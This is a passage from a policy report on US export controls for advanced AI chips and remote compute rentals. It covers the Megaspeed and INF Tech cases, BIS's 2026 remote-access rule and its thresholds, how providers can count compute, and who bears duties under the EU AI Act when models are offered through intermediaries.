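A list of names can also easily miss new companies run by the same people. People familiar with the business told the Wall Street Journal that Megaspeed's team now runs Novagate Cloud, a company set up in 2025. Novagate is not among the seven, but one of its Malaysian entities received at least $300 million of hardware containing Nvidia chips in the first five months of 2026. Novagate did not respond to the newspaper.

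### INF Tech in Jakarta

The other well-known case involves no alleged smuggling. The Wall Street Journal traced about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips to Jakarta, where an Indonesian company runs them for INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care. Lawyers consider the arrangement completely legal, according to Tom's Hardware.

Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server builder in Silicon Valley. PC Gamer reports that Inspur, a Chinese company on the US blacklist since 2023, owns a third of Aivres's parent company. Aivres then sold 32 server racks to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. Each rack of this type holds 72 chips, for a total of 2,304.

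According to Fudzilla, Indosat bought the racks only after Aivres had found INF Tech as the customer. Cloud providers more often buy machines first and then look for customers. When the customer comes first, the deal is closer to a purchase on the customer's behalf, although INF Tech never takes possession and Indosat can switch off its access. This order also makes commercial sense, because few companies would spend $100 million on racks without a likely customer.

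If this account is right, Aivres and Indosat both knew that INF Tech would be the user, and its role was hidden only from someone who relied on sales papers that named Indosat as the buyer.

### Moved chips and rented chips

PC Gamer's article nevertheless describes the racks as having "made their way to China". Press accounts often fail to distinguish moving a chip to a place where US rules forbid it from renting out a chip that stays where it is. For most of the period in question, moving the chip was illegal but renting it out usually was not. The main exception concerned weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. BIS warned in May 2025 that supplying chips to a data centre could require a licence if the data centre trained models for either purpose for companies headquartered in China. Since the remote access rule of November 2026, large rentals have also been subject to licensing.

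The Wall Street Journal's sources say that Megaspeed lawfully supplied Alibaba with computing from Malaysia, and that some of Megaspeed's servers went to Century Litong, a technology company in Shanghai, in violation of US controls.

| | Chips moved to China | Chips rented from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Where the machine is | Away from its declared site | At its declared site, with the customer logging in |
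| Allegation against Megaspeed | Some servers went to Shanghai | It ran chips in Malaysia for Alibaba |
| Reply | Megaspeed denies wrongdoing; Alibaba says Apex never diverted chips | Megaspeed calls its business lawful |
| Evidence that would settle it | Serial numbers found on site, matched to purchase and customs records | Contracts, bills and access logs |

Finding every chip in place would address only the first allegation. The same limit applies to Megaspeed's December 2025 statement, which concerned transfers of chips, and to the inventory of its processors that it has hired a US law firm to carry out. A simple count would be weak evidence even on that allegation, because a company could borrow machines for the day. The law firm would need to match each serial number to an invoice.

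### Five warning signs

According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists suspicious behaviour by buyers, known as red flags, and checks for sellers to make. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025) notes that the red flags are only examples and add to BIS's older advice on knowing the customer. A seller therefore can't assume a buyer is safe just because it matches none of them. The guidance also makes it harder for sellers to claim ignorance, because US rules oblige them to inquire when they see a warning sign.

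The Megaspeed and INF Tech cases suggest five signs that a seller, a data centre operator or an official could look for.

**A new company with large orders.** Little more than a year after changing its name, Megaspeed had $2 billion of commitments. This may be innocent, because renting out AI chips is a new business and investors often form a new company for each project. Signed data centre leases would help show whether it is, because a buyer who means to use the chips needs somewhere to run them. At an illustrative $40,000 per installed chip, $4.6 billion buys 115,000 chips. If eight of them draw 10 kilowatts, as H100s can, the fleet needs about 144 megawatts. One Malaysian operator, Bridge Data Centres, had set aside 68.4 megawatts for Megaspeed but told lenders in February 2026 that it had given the space to another company. An investigator could add up the other leases and see how much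 of the fleet they could accommodate.

A provider with only one large customer may be concealing the real user. Indosat reportedly bought all 32 racks for one customer, INF Tech, and Alibaba is the only large customer that press reports connect with Megaspeed. But many honest data centres also open with one large customer, which lenders like. The rental contract and a year's bills would show whether the provider runs a business of its own. The most important facts are who chose the hardware and who can decide to move it. If the customer controls both decisions, the company is a provider in little more than name.

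**Funding from the user.** Apex's reported $4.2 billion is close to the value of everything Megaspeed's group is known to have imported, although an unknown part of it went to other companies. Reuters' source called such prepayment common in the data centre industry, and it is a sensible way to reserve scarce capacity. The security agreement sets out what the lender receives if the borrower defaults, so it is the document to ask for. A right to cash or computing hours is ordinary, but a right to take the servers would give a company that could not have bought the chips a way to own them.

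A smaller question is who funded MSFusion's land purchase. On 27 August 2026, the seller's lawyers gave notice that MSFusion owed 225.9 million ringgit, and by 9 September it had paid in full. The seller did not identify the source of the money in its announcement. It may have been an ordinary bank loan, and the transfer record would show who sent the money.

Unclear ownership does not by itself show concealment, because ordinary companies also use holding companies, sole directors and rented addresses. For part of 2026, Swiftdata's registered address was a unit where a reporter found an interior design firm, which might mean concealment or a careless filing. A declaration of the beneficial owners and ultimate parent would help, but the person who signs it may be the one hiding the ownership. The bank's list of people authorised to move the company's money is harder to fake, because someone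 who controls a business will rarely let only other people manage its bank account. In Megaspeed's case, such a list might have shown whether Huang still had control after she left the board.

A company that refuses to name its users may be bound by a confidentiality agreement, or it may not know who they are, as often happens in colocation. If it does know, it could give the names to the authority in confidence, so that neither its supplier nor its competitors see them. A signed end-user statement settles the matter only if it agrees with the bills and the access logs. In the Li Ming case, prosecutors allege that the supplier received a false name.

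Any one of these signs is weak evidence. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 buyers are concealing a user, and that a given sign appears in 90 per cent of those 10 but also in 20 per cent of the honest 990. Checking for that sign would flag 9 concealers and 198 honest companies, so a flagged buyer has only a 4 per cent chance of being a concealer. If a buyer shows three such signs, and they are independent, the chance rises to about 48 per cent. The signs are not independent, because a new company is more likely to have one customer and to need that customer's money, so the true chance would be lower. That chance is high enough to justify asking for the documents but far too low to justify refusing the sale.

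Such a test would barely have flagged Indosat, because it was an established telecoms company with one customer for these racks, and the seller apparently knew who that customer was. Warning signs help to find hidden users. If a government objects to a rental in which every party knows the user, it has to regulate the rental itself, and to do that it needs a way to measure how much compute the customer receives.

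## Counting the compute that reaches the real user

The United States began regulating such rentals on 19 November 2026. Its earlier chip controls mostly concerned where a chip went and who received it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds a control that depends on how much computing power a foreign data centre supplies to covered companies, such as firms headquartered in China and their foreign subsidiaries. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. (Following an executive order, the text calls AI "Super Intelligence".)

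### The new control

Section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations, the main US rulebook on exports, requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to some data centres outside the United States. A supplier needs the licence if it has "knowledge" that the data centre provides, or will provide, covered companies with access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that this is so. The control applies to exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country. BIS decides applications case by case and, according to National Law Review, no licence exceptions apply.

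The control does not apply to data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. A covered company could therefore rent 8,000 H100s in Virginia without anyone needing a licence under this rule, but renting 800 in Johor would require one. An American court can order a data centre in Virginia to hand over records or cut off a customer, which is one defence of this difference. But officials first have to know which customer to ask about, and without the rule proposed in 2024, American providers may not have identified their foreign customers.

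### What 12 million TPP amounts to

A chip's TPP is calculated from the manufacturer's specifications by multiplying the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in a group.

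BIS did not translate the threshold into hardware, but National Law Review made these estimates:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

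The 800 chips in the invented chain total 12,665,600 TPP, which puts the affiliate's rental over the threshold. If the affiliate gave up 43 chips, the remaining 757 would total 11,984,824 TPP, which is under the threshold. If the 32 racks in the INF Tech arrangement in Jakarta are GB200 racks, they total about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the threshold.

A company needs few chips to reach this threshold. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced and has now formally rescinded, would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. In May 2025 BIS directed exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts. The 758 H100s in the table need about one megawatt, so a seller who still uses the 10-megawatt figure could overlook a customer with ten times the new limit. The threshold also becomes stricter as chips improve, because a covered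 company that replaces its H100s with B300s reaches it with fewer than a third as many chips.

TPP measures capacity, so the threshold does not depend on how long the customer rents the chips. A covered company that rents 750 H100s for three years stays below 12 million. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, those chips would perform about 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations, almost three times the amount at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A company that rents 1,500 H100s for one week exceeds the threshold, although it could perform only about 3.6 × 10²³ operations in that time. Counting capacity is practical because a seller can assess it before delivery, when nobody knows how long the customer will stay. But if the aim is to limit the training of powerful models, the rule is too lenient towards customers who rent fewer chips for longer.

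### One customer or all of them together

It is unclear whether the 12 million applies to each covered customer or to all of a data centre's covered customers combined. The rule's summary refers to data centres that supply "companies", while its preamble refers to computing power provided "to or for an entity". Lawyers have summarised it both ways. National Law Review's summary refers to access for "a company", whereas WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes BIS as counting the access that in-scope companies receive at a data centre.

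The difference affects ordinary providers. If three unrelated covered companies each rent 300 H100s in one hall, each has 4,749,600 TPP and together they have 14,248,800. The supplier needs a licence under the combined reading but not under the per-customer reading.

The combined reading seems more likely because the threshold describes what the data centre provides. This reading would also be harder to evade, since the developer could stay below the limit by renting through two affiliates if BIS counted each company separately. But a provider's legal position with one customer would then depend on how much its other customers rent. BIS could settle this with one sentence in the final rule, perhaps by counting each customer together with everyone who shares its ultimate parent. Until it does, the combined total is safer for providers to use.

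### Linked sites and indirect customers

BIS adds up covered companies' access across "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as networked facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital link is enough, so if the leasing firm in country B put 400 of the affiliate's chips in country C and 400 in another country, and ran them as one pool, the total would still be 12,665,600.

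The definition must require more than an internet connection, since almost every data centre has one. An operator with several sites could keep them separate, and Morrison Foerster suggests considering whether to keep the machines that serve covered companies apart from the rest. This is legitimate planning, but a provider could also use it to serve a covered company with 400 chips at each of two sites, never pooling them. This would work only if the customer could divide its work, for example by running a finished model for users in two regions.

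The control also applies when a covered company never logs in itself. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the preamble covers a customer from elsewhere that trains AI models for a covered company, takes part in training them or supplies models to it. The developer could not avoid the licence requirement by replacing the affiliate with a start-up in country A that had only local owners and trained a model on the 800 chips under a contract with the developer.

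This is sensible for training under contract but difficult for a company that sells access to its models. A model host might have 5,000 H100s and earn a tenth of its revenue from covered companies. A tenth of its capacity is 7,916,000 TPP, which is below the threshold, but all 5,000 chips total 79,160,000 TPP, and any of them may process a covered company's request. Neither method is obviously wrong. A count based on the share of requests would be closer to what the covered companies use, and the host already has the figures.

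### What the seller has to find out

A note to section 744.24 sets out how a seller can show that it lacked knowledge. BIS expects the seller to obtain information about the data centre's own know-your-customer checks and to be able to provide it. The checks must establish whether people or companies in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo directly or indirectly own or control any of the data centre's customers. National Law Review reports that BIS wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs.

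The checks cover more than the licence requirement does. If an investor in Shanghai owns 10 per cent of a Singaporean start-up, the seller should learn of the stake, but the start-up would not normally be a covered company. Holland & Knight thinks the note may extend "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. On that reading, the start-up might be a covered company if the investor's 10 per cent came with most of the votes. A seller would then need the shareholders' agreement as well as a list of shareholders.

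If a data centre cannot or will not provide the information, BIS presumes that the seller has knowledge unless the seller resolves the doubt before delivery. Some sellers can do this by calculating the data centre's maximum capacity. For example, a data centre with no linked sites and room for only 500 H100s can provide at most 7,916,000 TPP, which is too little to exceed the threshold even if every customer is a covered company.

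Elsewhere the presumption puts pressure on every party in the chain. The broker in country E, for example, kept no record of selling the leasing firm's chip time to the affiliate, so when the leasing firm next orders chips, it cannot tell the seller who uses the chips it already has. The seller must find out by other means, apply for a licence or refuse the order. The leasing firm therefore has a commercial reason to demand names from the broker, even though no authority has power over the broker.

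That pressure lasts only as long as the data centre wants more chips. A leasing firm that has all the hardware it needs has less to lose by staying silent, at least until it has to replace its machines. The seller also still relies on what the data centre tells it, and a presumption that penalises silence does little to stop the data centre from giving a false answer backed by plausible documents.

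### Changes of use after delivery

A data centre may have no covered customers when the chips arrive and take on several a year later. BIS treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a transfer within the country, which requires a licence even though no chip has moved. If the affiliate rents 700 H100s in January and another 58 in June, it crosses the threshold with the June contract.

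A seller that delivers without a licence must tell the recipient that switching to the restricted use later will need BIS's authorisation. It must also tell the recipient to follow BIS's guidance on knowing its customers, so the recipient cannot easily claim ignorance. But the seller has no stated duty to check later who is using the chips, so after delivery the count depends mainly on the data centre.

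The Bureau of Industry and Security says the owner, the operator of the data centre or another party making the transfer must obtain the licence. WilmerHale reads the requirement as applying to anyone who possesses or is responsible for the hardware, including an operator that did not import it. This leaves it unclear who must apply in a colocation arrangement. In the invented chain, the leasing firm is the most obvious applicant, but the colocation operator runs the building.

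Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) gives some support to YTL Power's claim that the rule does not affect colocation, because it describes the control as applying to operators of advanced chips rather than operators of buildings. The phrase "operator of the overseas data center" in the rule's preamble suggests the opposite. A colocation operator would be wise to require its tenants to obtain any necessary licence and to tell it when they have one.

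### Services that were already running

Data centres that supplied significant compute to covered companies before the rule's publication have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. A data centre that applies in good time could still miss the deadline if BIS is slow to issue the licence.

The rule's penalty is that the data centre may "face future export restrictions", which probably means difficulty buying more American chips. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition these licences would lift. If a data centre received its chips lawfully in 2025 and has served the same customer ever since, the chips have not moved and their use has not changed, so it is hard to say what act needs a licence. The rule also does not separately define "significant" for these services, although BIS seems to mean the 12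 million threshold.

The deadline matters a great deal for INF Tech's arrangement, because Indosat, the Indonesian telecoms company that runs the racks, would need a licence by 17 February to keep serving INF Tech without that risk. Indosat could keep operating the machines it already owns without applying, but a telecoms company that expects to buy chips for years has good reason to apply.

### The exemption for recommender systems

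No licence is necessary if the data centre supplies the compute exclusively for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. BIS exempts these systems because, in its view, they do not pose the same threat to national security. WilmerHale quotes the definition, which covers tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. A system that generates new content does not qualify. Anyone who relies on the exemption must file a report with BIS.

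The exemption could cover a large amount of compute, because online retailers and social media companies run recommenders for hundreds of millions of users. It is also hard to check, because recommenders run on the same chips as language models and some newer ones have a similar design. If a covered company rents 5,000 chips for its shopping app and uses 1,000 of them at night to train a chatbot, the bill still lists 5,000 chips. Because the exemption requires exclusive use, the night work would disqualify the whole rental, which gives the customer a strong reason to hide it and the provider a strong reason not to look.

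### The 50 per cent test

In the new rule, BIS also interprets an older control. Section 744.23(a)(3), in force since November 2023, requires a licence to supply advanced chips "for an entity" that is a covered company. When BIS did not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, exporters became unsure whether the older control still applied. BIS's guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

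In November BIS went further. According to the preamble, as quoted by Holland & Knight, "for an entity" includes chips supplied on a covered company's behalf. This applies, for example, when a covered company buys the chips indirectly or is the exclusive or primary remote user of the data centre's capacity. Primary means using more than 50 per cent of total compute.

The two tests catch different rentals. The examples below all use H100s and a single covered customer.

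| Chips in the data centre | Chips the customer uses | Aggregate TPP | Share of the total | Tests that require a licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 800 | 12,665,600 | 40% | The new threshold |
| 1,000 | 600 | 9,499,200 | 60% | The 50 per cent test |
| 1,000 | 800 | 12,665,600 | 80% | Both |
| 2,000 | 700 | 11,082,400 | 35% | Neither |
| Two linked sites of 1,000 | 400 at each | 12,665,600 | 40% | The new threshold |

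A share is harder to calculate than a total because BIS has to choose the denominator. The colocation hall in country C might hold 5,000 chips belonging to several tenants, including 800 owned by the leasing firm. The affiliate uses all 800, which is 16 per cent of the hall's chips but 100 per cent of the leasing firm's. If BIS used the hall's chips as the denominator, a covered company could fall below 50 per cent by choosing a provider in a large building. The leasing firm's chips are a better denominator, since the firm bought them and decides who uses them.

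Idle chips cause a similar problem. In a data centre with 1,000 chips, a covered company may rent 400 and other customers 300, leaving 300 idle. The covered company then has 40 per cent of the capacity but 57 per cent of the compute in use. The phrase "computing capacity" suggests that idle chips count towards the total, and a seller would prefer that reading because capacity is easier to predict than use.

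As worded, the 50 per cent test also has no minimum size. A covered company that used five of the eight chips in a small provider's only server would be the primary user. BIS seems unlikely to pursue such a case, but a compliance department cannot rely on that.

### Five countries, and perhaps the Emirates

The rule separately requires a licence for advanced chips going to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS sees a high risk that chips there will be diverted. A supplier does not need this licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the supplier reports to BIS monthly. That exception does not apply to section 744.24, so an American cloud company in Johor still has to count what it supplies to covered companies.

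The monthly reports will include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. This covers much of what an official would want in a register of chips. Malaysia has asked the United States for similar information. BIS will now receive it every month for American-owned sites in Malaysia, and licence applications should provide much of it for other sites there.

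Law firms disagree on whether the United Arab Emirates is on the list. Holland & Knight reports a new licence requirement for the UAE, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities. The rule's summary and preamble list only the five countries, as do WilmerHale, Morrison Foerster and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The UAE is therefore probably not among the countries the rule newly singles out for diversion risk.

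A supplier to the UAE may still need a licence. Morrison Foerster writes that the rule restores earlier requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The UAE has long been in D:4, which BIS uses for missile technology concerns. The practical difference is which licence exceptions are available, and a supplier would have to look that up in the regulations.

### The dispute over legal authority

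BIS regulates goods, software and technology, but whether that includes renting out time on a machine is disputed. WilmerHale quotes earlier BIS advice that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations. BIS reasoned that the provider ships nothing to the user. Cloud companies widely relied on this advice.

BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access through cloud services. Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* reports that the House passed it by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026. It has not become law, and supporters will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. WilmerHale infers that BIS had thought it needed a new statute to control remote access.

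BIS answers that the control applies to hardware. A supplier needs a licence to deliver a chip when it knows about a certain use, and American export law has restricted goods by end use for decades, such as those that would contribute to missiles or nuclear weapons. The regulations already define a transfer within a country as a change of end use or end user, so there is some basis for treating a new rental as a transfer. Support for the bill need not be an admission that BIS lacks this power, since an agency may want Congress to confirm a power it believes it has.

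These arguments work better for some parts of the rule than for others. BIS has its strongest case on new deliveries, because a chip crosses a border or changes hands and the seller knows what it is for. The case is less clear for a change of use after delivery. The 90-day requirement for existing services is the weakest of the forward-looking parts, because BIS has not said which transfer the licence would authorise.

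BIS's claim about the past is even more doubtful. BIS says the 2023 control "is not, and has never been limited" to cases in which a covered company receives or directly uses the chips. If so, companies that supplied a data centre mainly for a covered company would have been breaking the rule for up to three years, and BIS tells them to submit a voluntary self-disclosure. But National Law Review says the 2023 rule did not expressly include computing delivered as a service, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier deployments contestable.

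BIS's May 2025 warning about data centres is also evidence against the claim that the law already required a licence whenever a Chinese company was the main remote user. The warning was limited to weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, which would have been a strange way to inform exporters of such a broad requirement. This is not conclusive, because the warning could still have had a purpose for smaller rentals. But a company that read the 2023 rule, the older advice and the 2025 warning together could reasonably have concluded that an ordinary commercial rental was lawful.

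If INF Tech is the exclusive user of the racks, then on BIS's reading the sale needed a licence from the beginning, even though lawyers considered the arrangement legal. Aivres, which built the servers, would then have to choose between disclosing a violation that a court might never have recognised and saying nothing about a transaction that is well known in the industry.

A court may not settle the question soon, because the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind these rules, exempts BIS from most of the ordinary procedure for challenging an agency's regulations. A judge might first consider it when BIS penalises somebody.

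BIS's commitment to the rule is also in some doubt. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies do not usually disclaim authorship of their own regulations, and WilmerHale takes the phrase as a sign of disagreement within the government. BIS will still decide the applications.

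### What a provider can measure

Whatever the courts decide, a provider can apply the 12 million test without looking at a customer's data. It needs to know what type of chip each customer uses and how many the customer can use at once, both of which are in the order or the bill. It also needs to know who owns the customer, which is usually harder to find out.

Laws that set thresholds in total operations, such as those in the EU and New York, require a different calculation, which Heim and colleagues call compute accounting. The provider multiplies the number of chips by their rated speed, the time in use and the share of the rated speed that the chips achieve.

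The affiliate's 800 H100s would perform about 6.2 × 10²⁴ operations if they ran at full speed for 90 days. Real training falls well short of that because chips wait for data and for one another. At 30 to 50 per cent of full speed, the total is between 1.8 and 3.1 × 10²⁴. The provider can narrow the range with power readings or the chips' own activity counters, if its contract allows it to read them.

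A provider's estimate can also be wrong by a factor of two if it does not know whether the customer is using 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. An H100 performs about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and some developers now train partly in 8 bits. TPP avoids this problem because it multiplies operations per second by the bit length, which cancels the difference. A provider also sees only the total for an account, which may include failed runs, small experiments and several models. If a law concerns the compute used for one model, the provider therefore has to get that figure from the customer.

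It is harder to tell with certainty what kind of work the chips are doing. In a typical large training run, the chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, so power use and network traffic rise and fall together every few seconds. A model that answers users is busier when its users are awake, and its machines exchange less data with one another.

Repeating the measurement corrects random mistakes, but a classifier that misreads an unusual model will probably misread it every hour. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier with 95 per cent accuracy. If its mistakes were all random, a provider could take a reading every hour and go with the majority, and after a day it would almost never be wrong. A customer can also disguise its work by adding pointless calculations, but these use up chip time it has paid for, which limits how much it can afford to hide.

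Since 2024, developers have put much more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and learns from those that score well. Many of the chips used for this are generating text, as they would for a paying user. In 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way, using contributors' machines around the world to write the answers and a central cluster to update the model. A provider that could see only one contributor's machine would probably have concluded that it was running a finished model.

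This matters for the recommender exemption and for any law that applies only to training, but not for the 12 million test, which covers compute for any purpose. BIS could ask providers that rely on the exemption to keep power and traffic records for a sample of machines. The records would not prove that a customer ran only recommenders, but a sudden change in power use or traffic would give BIS a reason to ask what had happened.

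### What resale and splitting hide

A provider's count is accurate only for its direct customers. If a data centre rents 2,000 H100s to a reseller, the data centre's bill shows one customer with 31,664,000 TPP. The reseller may have rented 500 of the chips to one covered company, 300 to another and the rest to local businesses. The two covered companies together exceed the threshold, but only the reseller can know this. The data centre's power readings would be of little help because they don't show who owns the reseller's customers.

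The presumption of knowledge gives the data centre a reason to ask the reseller for these figures. The reseller could protect its customer list by supplying only the total for all covered companies, without their names. But a total without names is difficult to verify, so the data centre should at least be able to see the names on request.

Splitting a rental across unconnected providers is harder to detect, because every provider's answer can be complete and correct. The affiliate could rent 700 H100s from each of three firms that have 1,500 chips apiece. Each firm supplies 11,082,400 TPP, or 47 per cent of its capacity, so none of the rentals needs a licence under either test. The affiliate ends up with 2,100 chips and 33,247,200 TPP, nearly three times the threshold. No provider has a duty to find out what the others supply.

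Training one model across three sites used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange so much data. It is still slower and more awkward than using a single cluster, but in 2024 Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on machines spread over three continents. Each group of machines worked alone for a while before combining results. A covered company that did the same would be linking the sites itself, through its own software, and it is unclear whether that would make them "linked data centres". Even if it did, the providers would have no way of knowing that the sites were linked.

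Many uses do not need a link between the sites. The affiliate could train a separate model at each site, or run copies of a finished model at all three. For such work, 2,100 chips split across three sites are almost as useful as 2,100 at one.

Somebody who can see rentals from all the providers has to add them up. BIS receives licence applications, but a rental below the threshold does not produce one. BIS could require providers that buy American chips to report any covered company renting more than 2 million TPP, which is 127 H100s. A company would then need at least seven providers to exceed 12 million without appearing in any report. Small customers would be unaffected, and a provider that already checks ownership would have only a few lines to file. The reports would still miss a covered company that had hidden its parent from every provider.

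## Overseeing models offered through third parties

A company that only wants answers from a finished model can open an account with a model host and pay for each request. It does not have to rent chips, so counting chips will not reveal it. The host's machines serve thousands of customers at once, and no single customer's share can sensibly be expressed in TPP.

Model access is also easier to resell than compute. A compute reseller passes on whole machines, usually for days or months, but a model reseller can pass on a single request and choose a different supplier for the next. *KeyPooling* (2026) estimates that OpenRouter, an American company that forwards requests to many hosts, may have handled about 2 per cent of the text that language models processed worldwide in May 2026. The paper also cites a US government dataset containing 97.5 million requests to one family of models through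 OpenRouter in four weeks. That is about 40 requests a second, far too many to ask who is behind each one.

Anyone with suitable machines can also host open weights (the published weights of a model), and the developer then has no accounts to close.

### Four ways to offer a model

A model is easiest for an authority to oversee when the developer offers it through its own service. The developer runs the model, signs up the users, keeps the logs and can close accounts, so one company can answer most of the authority's questions.

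Many developers also sell through a large cloud company's catalogue. OpenAI's models, for example, are available on Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Bedrock. The user has a contract with the cloud company, which checks the user's identity, sends the bill and normally keeps the logs. The developer learns only what its agreement with the cloud company allows. An authority that asks the developer for records will therefore probably be asking the wrong company. The cloud company is easy to find and has a lot to lose by refusing to answer.

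A routing service stands between users and several hosts. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), the router checks that the user may use the service, selects an account with a host, and forwards the request. If that account belongs to the router, the host sees only the router. Some routers instead forward the user's own credentials, so the host can identify the user.

*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a host's promise not to store prompts does not cover any records the router keeps. OpenRouter says it keeps data about each request but stores the text only if the user opts in. An investigator might therefore learn from OpenRouter that an account sent 10,000 requests on a certain day, but not what they contained.

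Routers and resellers can also share suppliers without disclosing it. Hosts often save the processed beginning of a long prompt so they don't have to process it again, and normally reserve the saved copy for the account that sent it. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* cites measurements by Ji and colleagues, who tested 39 reseller endpoints and found shared access to such copies. This suggests hidden links further up the supply chain, but does not identify the supplier.

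An independent host of an open-weight model holds the user records and can close accounts. The developer might sue the host for breaking the licence, but it cannot cut off access to the model. Closing an account is less effective with open-weight models because the user can move to another host that offers the same model.

| Arrangement | Who knows the user | Who can cut off one user | What the developer can do |
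|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Developer | Developer | Close the account |
| Cloud company's catalogue | Cloud company | Cloud company | Ask the cloud company to act, or withdraw the model |
| Routing or resale service | Router or reseller | Router or reseller | Close the router's account, which cuts off everyone behind it |
| Independent host of open weights | Host | Host | Enforce the licence in court, if it has been broken |

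### Who counts as the provider in the EU

The AI Act places the duties for a general-purpose model on its "provider", but when several companies are in the chain, it isn't obvious which one that is. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to identify the provider in the usual cases. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, according to its *General FAQ*. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

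A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The 800 chips in the hypothetical chain, running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, would exceed that number of operations in under four days.

The provider is the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based. Offering the model to EU customers through an online interface or a cloud service counts as placing it on the market. In one of the European Commission's examples, a developer that uploads its model to another company's repository is still the provider.

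Suppose country D is an EU member. If the affiliate in country A sells the model under its own name, it is the provider and needs a representative in the EU under Article 54. If the affiliate trained the model for its parent, and the parent puts the model on the market, the parent is the provider. The reseller in country D is the only company in the chain that the EU can easily reach, but it is not the provider because it neither developed nor commissioned the model. It is unclear whether selling the model under its own brand would change that.

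A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Suppose the affiliate trained its model with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take its 800 chips about seven months. A host would become a provider if its modification used more than 2 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take the same chips 73 days. A modification using 5 × 10²² operations would take them less than two days, and the affiliate would remain the only provider.

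If the host does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one that poses systemic risk. The affiliate's model is below the systemic-risk threshold, so the host would become a provider after 3.3 × 10²² operations, or about 29 hours on the 800 chips. The two-day customisation would now be enough to make the host a provider. A host therefore has a good reason to ask how much compute the developer used.

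The new provider has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them, and it needs a representative if it is outside the EU. If the original model posed systemic risk, the new provider must also notify the Commission and take on the safety and security duties for the modified model.

Compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. Training a model to stop refusing harmful requests can take far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission could still treat a company that did this as a provider, because the one-third test is only indicative and a significant change in systemic risk is enough. But a host that had relied on the one-third threshold would have grounds to complain. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the test at present.

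### When nobody has the duties

A developer can avoid becoming a provider by excluding the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must cover both distribution of the model and its use in products intended for the EU. If another company builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU despite this, that company becomes the model's provider. A small firm that sells a translation app could then have to give the AI Office documentation about training that it never saw. This gives the firm a strong reason to choose another model, and the Commission may intend that effect.

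The guidelines do not settle what happens if a host offers the excluded model to EU customers without building it into anything. The developer has excluded the EU and the host did not develop the model, so there may be no provider until a customer builds a product on it.

A more common gap comes from the exemption for free and open-source models that pose no systemic risk. The developer of such a model does not have to appoint a representative or provide technical documentation to the authorities, and needs only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. If a host in country D runs the affiliate's published model unchanged, the host has no duties for the model, and the affiliate has only those two.

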